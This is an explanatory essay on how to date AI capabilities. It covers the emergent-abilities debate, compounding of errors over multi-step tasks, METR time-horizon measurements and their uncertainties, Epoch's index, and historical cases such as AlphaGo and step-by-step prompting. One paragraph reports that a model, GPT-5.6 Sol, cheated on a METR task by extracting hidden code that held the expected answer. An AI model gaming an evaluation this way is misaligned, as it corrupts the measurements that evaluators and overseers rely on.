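Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by scoring the same GPT-3 outputs in two ways. On multiplication and addition problems with longer answers, the share of perfect answers jumped as the models grew. The number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer fell much more smoothly. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models performed above chance, which a smaller test could not detect.

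"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines the BIG-Bench results that Jason Wei had listed as emergent. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is all-or-nothing, like exact match, so a model can raise the probability of the right option from 5% to 30% and still score zero because it rates another option at 40%. The paper also produces jumps on purpose in image-recognition networks, by giving credit only when a network classifies several images in a row correctly.

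*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a case in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer consists of three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Because the largest model is 13 times the size of the second, accuracy per digit rose less for each doubling in size between those two models than between the first two. The calculation is crude, because some sums have four digits and tokens don't necessarily match digits, but most of the apparent jump disappears when accuracy is estimated per digit.

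Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some of the emergent abilities reported in language models seem to be products of the analysis. They did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and the debate has continued since.

### Ten steps and two dates

The same arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose a task has 10 steps, and a system gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability p^10, which is about 0.1% if p is 0.5, 35% if p is 0.9 and 90% if p is 0.99. Now suppose p starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year.

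| Year | Steps done correctly | Whole task done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Full success passes a threshold when p reaches the tenth root of that threshold. For 1%, p has to reach 0.63, which happens after about 1.3 years. For 50%, it has to reach 0.93, which happens after about 4.3 years. One person might date the capability from the first detectable successes and another from the point where the system succeeds more often than it fails. Their dates would be about three years apart, although the system improved at the same rate throughout.

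Someone who looked only at the last column would see almost nothing for two years and then an apparent breakthrough between years 3 and 5. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a score that switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold can jump even if the underlying quantity rises only in arbitrarily small steps.

The straight line is a simplification. Real systems rarely reach 100%, and progress often slows near the top, which would delay the higher thresholds further. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that slow progress in per-step accuracy can still matter a great deal for long tasks. If p is constant and the steps are independent, the longest task that a system completes with probability s has ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is about 7 steps if p is 0.9, 69 if it is 0.99 and 693 if it is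 0.999. This is one reason an agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, may grow quickly while its scores on short tests barely move.

### When the steps are not independent

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that steps succeed independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false for language models. Suppose half the ten-step tasks are easy, with p = 1 at every step, and half are hard, with p = 0.8. The average is still 0.9 per step, but the system completes about 55% of the tasks instead of the 35% predicted under independence, because its errors are concentrated in the hard half.

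In tests on AI agents, success rates have been both higher and lower than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave agents long chains of dependent tasks that involved calls to other software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them separately, so the formula predicts a 35% success rate on a chain of 20, but its measured rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap came from the grading, which checked the end of the chain and the earlier steps it depended on, so some harmless mistakes didn't count as failures.

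In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), by contrast, agents got worse over long runs. Their accuracy per step averaged 0.58 in the first third and 0.44 in the last third, and an agent that had made one error rarely recovered. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) describes a similar effect in programming. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

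*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, calls independent errors a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It seems right to use p^10 this way, as the curve to expect if nothing unusual happened, and to compare the real curve with it. *Benchmarking the Residual* recommends measuring the success rate of each stage separately and multiplying the results. If an agent fixes each of four bugs independently with probability 0.8, it will fix all four 41% of the time, so a score near 41% would not be evidence of a special weakness on long tasks.

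### A jump on Korean reasoning questions

A small Korean benchmark shows how difficult the comparison can be. For *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote a program that generates questions about Korean holidays, traditional dates, ages and zodiac signs. A typical question asks for the lunar calendar date three days after a birthday that the speaker mentions on a national holiday. The date questions take five steps and the zodiac questions up to seven.

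Son and colleagues plotted the scores of 19 models against their training computation. Scores were near zero up to a reported 2×10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 45%. The jump probably belongs nearer 10²⁴ operations. The researchers place it between the models EXAONE3.5-32B and Qwen2.5-14B, and estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that formula, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach 2×10²⁵ operations, over ten times what Qwen's developers reported.

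To find the cause, Son and colleagues set aside the five best models and fitted a straight line to the other models' accuracy at each step. The lines predicted the best models' accuracy on every intermediate step but not on the last. In the zodiac questions, the last step is a simple division, which is unlikely to be a new ability. They therefore propose that errors accumulated over the steps and made steady progress look sudden.

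This is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. If errors accumulated gradually, the later intermediate steps should also have begun to depart from a straight line, but they didn't. The near-zero scores are also imprecise because each of the two sets has only 50 questions. A model that can solve 1% of such questions has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a set. A larger test might have found some ability well before the apparent jump.

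### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Other researchers have found sudden changes that remain under gentler scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They compared scores with the *pre-training loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. This threshold was about the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

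For the two exam datasets, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, also began to improve only below the threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. With four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the models did not achieve that until they passed the threshold.

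This is a serious reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, who had used the Brier score to make the sudden jumps in several abilities disappear. It shows that a smooth measure can also mislead, by recording progress before there is any. But Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a leap, since scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. The bend gives a good date for when a model becomes better than guessing, but little indication of when it would reach, say, 80%. The 2.2 threshold also doesn't carry over to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

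Berti and colleagues raise a different problem with partial credit. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Counting wrong tokens measures how similar an answer looks to the correct one, which may have little to do with skill at arithmetic. They also cite tasks on which scores jumped despite partial credit, such as translation from French to English. The translation example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score used, BLEU, rewards matching runs of words, and Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that BLEU itself can exaggerate small improvements.

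Chance in training can also produce a jump. Before training, a developer sets the network's weights to random values determined by a number called the *seed*. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups still appeared when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of loss.

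Developers seldom train a large model more than once, so a scaling curve usually has only one run at each size. Depending on the random seeds, the same method could produce a smooth curve or one with a sudden jump. If these findings hold for large models, the date of a first success depends partly on luck, and an equally good method may have failed a year earlier only because of its seed.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained a small Qwen model 80 times on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The versions near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A jump on such a test may therefore show when a model learned the format rather than when it learned law or history. The format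 probably doesn't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose from the start.

The clearest evidence of a jump inside a model comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied the Pythia models, whose developers had saved copies at many points in training, and used ten seeds for each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The answer was a single token, so errors could not accumulate. The researchers tracked the probability of that token instead of marking the answer right or wrong, so a scoring threshold could not create a jump. The probability stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

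The jump coincided with a change in *attention*, the part of the network that determines which earlier words affect the next one. When the researchers transferred the later copy's attention patterns to the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. Larger models learned the patterns sooner on average, but the timing varied with the random seed. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the main tests used single prompts. A broad capability such as passing a law exam draws on many such skills, which may arrive at different times, so the overall score may rise smoothly.

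Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang, who analysed two collections of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks. But an average over thousands of models can be smooth even if each model acquired some of its skills suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

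### Is a real jump enough for emergence?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think both sides have used the word "emergence" too loosely. In physics, a property is emergent if a simpler description of the system becomes possible at a higher level. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without tracking each molecule. Before calling a language model's ability emergent, Krakauer and colleagues would want evidence that the network had formed compact internal representations that explain its performance. They list five signs to look for, including compression, generalisation to different tasks and a reorganisation of the network as it grows.

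By this standard, a surprising score is not enough to show emergence, which need not be sudden. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last line, and then work perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence, though the improvement is as abrupt as any in the plots from 2022.

This objection concerns the explanation of a capability more than its date. The program with the missing line has an exact onset, whatever one calls it. But "emerged in 2022" could mean that the scores jumped, that the model changed suddenly or that it formed a new internal representation, and each claim needs different evidence. It is safer for a timeline to record when a system "first scored above 50%".

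### Plotting partial credit beside full success

The practical check is to score the same outputs twice, once for complete success and once with partial credit, and to plot the two curves together. If the complete-success score jumps while the partial-credit score rises steadily, the scoring method probably produced the jump. If both jump at the same point, the system probably changed, though the cause may still be outside the model. *CurveShift* (2026) notes that new models often arrive together with new software around them, so a higher score reflects both. Running the old model with the new software, where possible, can separate the two effects.

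The partial-credit measure has to suit the task. For a calculation, the share of correct intermediate steps is usually better than the share of correct digits. For a multiple-choice test, the probability of the right option relative to the wrong ones is better than its probability alone, which can rise just because the model has learned what answers look like. The plot should also mark the score a system would get by guessing.

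A test needs enough questions to detect rare successes. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and the test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording even one success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, such as varying the prompts, separating easy questions from hard ones and looking for changes inside the model that precede the jump.

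When the two curves cross the threshold at different times, both dates belong in the record. In the ten-step example, the system does 80% of the steps correctly after 3 years but completes 80% of the tasks only after about 4.8 years. The later date matters to someone who needs finished work and has nobody to correct it. The earlier date is more useful to a forecaster, who could have seen in year 3 that full success was close even though the system still failed almost nine in ten tasks.

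## Reading a date off a trend line

Many capabilities have no memorable first success, so we have to date them by when scores passed a threshold, using models released months apart. The best-known series of such scores is the *time horizon*, published by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It expresses a model's ability as a length of human work, so readers may be tempted to name the month in which AI could first do a two-hour task.

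METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). AI agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, seemed to have more trouble stringing steps together than carrying out single steps. The time human experts needed for a task was also a good predictor of whether a model could do it.

### From task times to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark each one. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

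METR finds these times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timing them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The professionals get the same instructions as the AI agent and have never seen the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, not experienced staff, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

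Next, METR gives the model a set of tools and runs it on every task, typically six to eight times. Each run either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve that gives the model's probability of success on a task that takes a human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Fitting the curve finds the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 0.8, or h × (1/4)^(1/β).

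On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.81. The curve then predicts a success rate of 89% on ten-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

The 137 minutes measure how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. GPT-5's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model eight times on one task is therefore much less informative than running it once on eight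 tasks.

To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws new samples of tasks and runs from its data and refits the curve each time. It then plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space. From 2019 to early 2025, the leading models lay close to a straight line, and their horizons doubled about every seven months. We can date the capability by the release of the first model above the threshold or by the point where the fitted line crosses it.

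### The first two-hour capability

Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks, and the date is the day the first model to reach it was publicly released. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 fell short with a time horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5 passed with 138. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also moved to new testing software and re-estimated the models' time horizons.

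| Model | Release | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

*50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.*

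On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 121 minutes, which moved the date of the first two-hour horizon from August to April 2025, although the models themselves had not changed. The new tasks account for most of this shift. When METR ran o3 on the original tasks with the new software, its horizon fell to 78 minutes.

The April date depends on a margin of one minute. While checking the software, METR also got values of 116 and 119 minutes for o3 on the new tasks, either of which would move the date back to August. If the intervals are roughly symmetrical on a log scale, the chance that o3's horizon exceeds two hours is about 20% on the original tasks and 50% on the new ones. For GPT-5, the chance rises from about 65% to 97%. These rough figures suggest that even the August date was uncertain until METR changed the tasks.

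The table also predates a correction. METR had been fitting its curves with a penalty on steep slopes, which made them all slightly too shallow. A shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so this inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the reduction for recent models at up to 20%, with smaller changes for earlier ones. GPT-5 would therefore stay above two hours, since it would have to fall by 44% to drop below. o3 may not, because a fall of 1% would put it below two hours again, so it is worth checking its current value in METR's data before citing April.

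Even if o3 is excluded, GPT-5 may not have been the first model to cross the threshold. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks and left out Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Grok 4 had scored 109 minutes on the original tasks, and a 10% increase would have put it over the threshold.

A trend line is less sensitive to such near misses. On a log scale, a straight line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 crosses two hours in mid-July 2025 with the original figures and in late May with the new ones, so the date moves by seven weeks instead of almost four months. However, there may have been no model with a two-hour horizon on the day the line crosses. The line can be used to date the general level of the technology, but not to decide which developer got there first.

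### Asking for 80% instead of 50%

Many people would not say a system can do a task if it fails half the time. Requiring an 80% success rate delays the date by much more than changing the tasks did.

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes, about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. The 80% horizon therefore has to double about 2.5 times (log₂ 5.5) to reach 137 minutes. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 131 days for models since 2023, so this would take between 11 and 16 months. A capability that dates from August 2025 at 50% success would date from between June and December 2026 at 80%.

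This assumes that the 50% and 80% trends run in parallel, and METR considers them very similar. They are exactly parallel if every model has the same slope β, because the ratio between the two horizons is then the same for every model. METR found that fitting one shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than its usual method of fitting a separate slope for each model.

With separate slopes, though, the gap has not been constant. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, a gap of more than three doublings. Part of this may come from the shape of the curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the fitted slope becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15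 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. So a strictly better model could appear to reach a 50% threshold later.

Higher reliability standards are even harder to date. GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, but METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

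### How many weeks an error is worth

An error in the horizon produces an error in the date. If a change in the analysis multiplies every model's horizon by k, the trend crosses a given threshold earlier by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ k. With a doubling time of 131 days, doubling every horizon brings the date forward by 131 days.

The conversion works only if the doubling time holds steady. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR normally estimates task times from successful human attempts only and treats those estimates as exact. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts and uncertain times, the horizons changed a good deal, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

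| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep slopes | Down by up to 20% | Up to 6 weeks later |
| Other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% | Up to 12 weeks later |
| Allowing for noise in human times | Down by about 30%, possibly by 0–60% | About 10 weeks later, possibly 0–25 |
| Counting failed human attempts | Up by 28–47% | 7–10 weeks earlier |
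| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 19 weeks either way |
| Consistent error in human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | 22 weeks either way |

The top three rows and the sampling row come from METR's estimates for its most recent models, and the other two come from ErnestScribbler's analysis. The effects on the date are calculated from the 131-day doubling time. Most are no more than a few months, because when progress is rapid, even a large error in the horizon shifts the date only modestly. If progress slowed, the same errors would shift the date more.

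The choice of tasks matters most, and it affects models unevenly. When METR changed the tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, but those of two GPT-4 versions fell, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 (35%) and from 8.5 to 3.6 (57%). The March 2023 version of GPT-4 passed five minutes on the original tasks, but even the November 2023 version falls short on the new ones, so the date of the first five-minute horizon moves at least eight months later, while the two-hour date moved earlier. The same revisions shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

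Nguyen and Fithian's analysis helps explain why estimates of short horizons are so unstable. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary freely with time. They found that difficulty for AI systems barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Within that flat range, a small change in a model's success rate can produce a large change in its estimated horizon, so a date interpolated across it deserves little trust. The same pattern means that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

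### Above 16 hours

There are few tasks at the long end of the scale. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. It estimated the rest, and calculates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, because tasks with overestimated lengths are more likely to rank near the top.

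A few such tasks can largely determine a model's score. Without the tasks that METR had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7. METR traces nearly all of this drop to a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR gave Opus 4.6 an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and said she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already describes the new tasks as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.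 The task set can still support a claim that a model reached roughly 16 hours by a certain date, but not a date for the first 30-hour or 40-hour capability.

METR's list of models also has gaps. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and by the summer of 2026 it had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. "The first model METR measured above eight hours" is therefore a safer claim than "the first model above eight hours".

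Cheating can also leave a model without a usable time horizon. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported that the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. A date based on that horizon would depend on those choices too.

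In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgement. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but their human times are again mostly estimates, so the times for the longest tasks are still uncertain.

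Results on the judgement tasks were different. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Neither rating can be converted into hours, so these results can't yet be plotted on the trend line.

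The gap may be large in ordinary work too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the new rate, and Naam argues that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than that. But the longer horizons are Naam's estimates from another index, not METR measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

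### Epoch AI's index

That other index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score using item-response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. A model gets more credit for passing a test that other strong models fail. Because the method doesn't require measuring how long tasks take people, Epoch can cover a wider range of tests than METR, but its units have no meaning outside the scale. A score of 150 only places a model relative to other models, whereas a two-hour horizon also gives some idea of the tasks a model can do.

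The choice of benchmarks can decide which model comes first. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164. With a threshold of 165, only Astra passes on the overall index and only Fable 5.1 on the software index.

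The units also limit what a trend in the index can show. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. This objection matters less for dating than for claims about the speed of progress, because finding the first model above a threshold only requires putting the models in the right order. Equal steps matter when someone interpolates between two releases or converts a difference in scores into months.

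METR's horizons may have a similar weakness, despite their familiar units. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives each system a general ability score as well as a time horizon. After rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR may therefore have ranked the models well but given them doubtful times. If so, the claim that GPT-5 was ahead of o3 is better supported than the claim that GPT-5 could do two-hour tasks.

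Comparing indices can also reveal a change in slope that makes dates read off a single straight line unreliable. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to its own index, METR's horizons, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that allows each model only five attempts. Progress had sped up on all but WeirdML. The best fit used separate lines for older models and for *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and became common from late 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A single line through both groups would therefore give the wrong date for any threshold crossed near the change. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate, and dates extrapolated into the future depend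 on which curve is used.

A high rank on Epoch AI's index does not guarantee usable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

### When to give a range

A single date is reasonable when one model is clearly above the threshold, every earlier candidate is clearly below it, and changes to the tasks or the analysis don't reverse the order. A range is better when the threshold falls inside the uncertainty intervals of several models, or when two defensible versions of the measure give different models as the first to pass. The range should run from the release of the earliest plausible model to the release of the first model that passes under every version.

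For 50% success on METR's two-hour software tasks, that gives April to August 2025, from the release of o3 to that of GPT-5. The entry should name the task version and mention the March 2026 correction, so that later readers can tell whether a new date comes from learning more about the models or from another change in the measurement. For 80% success on tasks of about the same length, the estimate is June to December 2026, which the entry should mark as an extrapolation until a model's measured result confirms it. Above the level the tasks can measure, the entry should give a bound, such as "about 16 hours or more by May 2026".

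## Choosing which event gives the date

The range of April to August 2025 for two-hour tasks is based on release dates, which are easy to look up. But a model can do a task before its developer releases it, and sometimes before anyone notices that it can. A capability can be dated by at least eight different events.

| Event | What is true from then on | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | Weights with the capability exist | Risk: when could someone first have stolen or misused it? |
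| Behaviour first elicited | Somebody has got the system to do the task | Research history: when did people discover it? |
| Private demonstration | Chosen witnesses have seen it | Research history: who was ahead at the time? |
| Announcement | The public has heard the claim | How rivals, investors and governments reacted |
| Publication | Others can read how it works | Research history: when could others build on it? |
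| Independent check | Outsiders have confirmed it | Scoring forecasts |
| Public release | Anyone can use it | Risk of widespread misuse |
| Routine use | People rely on it in ordinary work | Economic effect |

Someone who assesses risk should usually take the earliest event, such as the end of training, because a thief who copies the model's weights can use them before the announcement. An economist who studies translators' wages needs to know when clients began to use the model.

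The events don't always come in this order, and some never happen. OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3 when some of them found out how to make it multiply. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, its Go program.

### Go, from 2015 to 2018

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-size board without a head start. The match took place in private, but Toby Manning of the British Go Association refereed it, so DeepMind isn't the only source for the date. The public learned of the match in January 2016, when DeepMind published a paper in *Nature*. At the end of 2015, a prediction that no program would beat a professional that year therefore still seemed right, even though AlphaGo had done so in October.

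In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in front of a large online audience. This is the date most people remember, and it is a good choice if the capability being dated is beating an elite player in public. A newer version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, 3–0 in May 2017. Neither score proves that the program was the better player. Against an equal opponent, a player has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five and a 12.5% chance of winning three out of three.

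*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, AI Impacts, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017 and doesn't rely only on AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie that May. In October 2017, DeepMind revealed another version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one would win more than half.

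The 11% follows from the Elo formula. Winning 89% of games corresponds to a lead of about 363 points, and winning 11% corresponds to an equal deficit, so the two cancel out. A player with an 11% chance per game would win three in a row only about once in 750 matches, so Grace's premise is very safe. The assumption that a lead over other programs carries over to games against people is weaker, as it was with the chess ratings. Still, 2017 looks right, and it is consistent with AI Impacts' choice of 2006 for superhuman chess.

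A date given to the month would need more care. DeepMind revealed the new version in October 2017, so its training must have ended earlier. The date is later for ordinary players, who could run a very strong program themselves by May 2018, when Facebook released ELF OpenGo. That program had won all 14 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

### Step-by-step prompting

People could use GPT-3 before they discovered one of its capabilities. OpenAI described the model in May 2020, and it failed at most multiplication problems. Players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon could use it through "Dragon" mode. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), players and early OpenAI customers discovered in July 2020 that GPT-3 could solve such problems if a fictional character talked through them one step at a time.

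The records from that summer are informal. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists two tweets dated 17 July 2020 and anonymous posts on the message board 4chan, in which players questioned characters such as Holo, a wolf spirit from a Japanese novel series. Robertson (2020), in *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, described a more elaborate method but called the idea unoriginal. One copy of GPT-3 picked out the first number in a list while another kept a running total, so that together they added up the list.

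None of this evidence shows how often GPT-3 succeeded. One reader of Robertson's post tried similar prompts in AI Dungeon and got nothing nearly as good, and another warned that the most impressive examples may be those in which the human's work is hardest to see. The evidence therefore supports July 2020 as the date people first got GPT-3 to calculate in steps, but it doesn't support any claim about how reliably GPT-3 did so.

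In late 2021, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) reported scores for models that wrote intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so answering at once leaves it little computation for a long calculation. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and lets it read its own earlier results. Gwern suspects that models don't do this unprompted because people rarely show their working in the text that models learn from.

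In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al.) put eight worked examples in ordinary language into the prompt. In May, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu et al.) replaced the examples with the words "Let's think step by step". By November, a program described in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* had found a slightly better sentence, which asked the model to work in steps "to be sure we have the right answer".

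| Published | Prompt | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Scratchpad, four examples | Google model, 137 billion parameters | Polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| January 2022 | Eight worked examples | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| May 2022 | "Let's think step by step" | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| May 2022 | "Let's think step by step" | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
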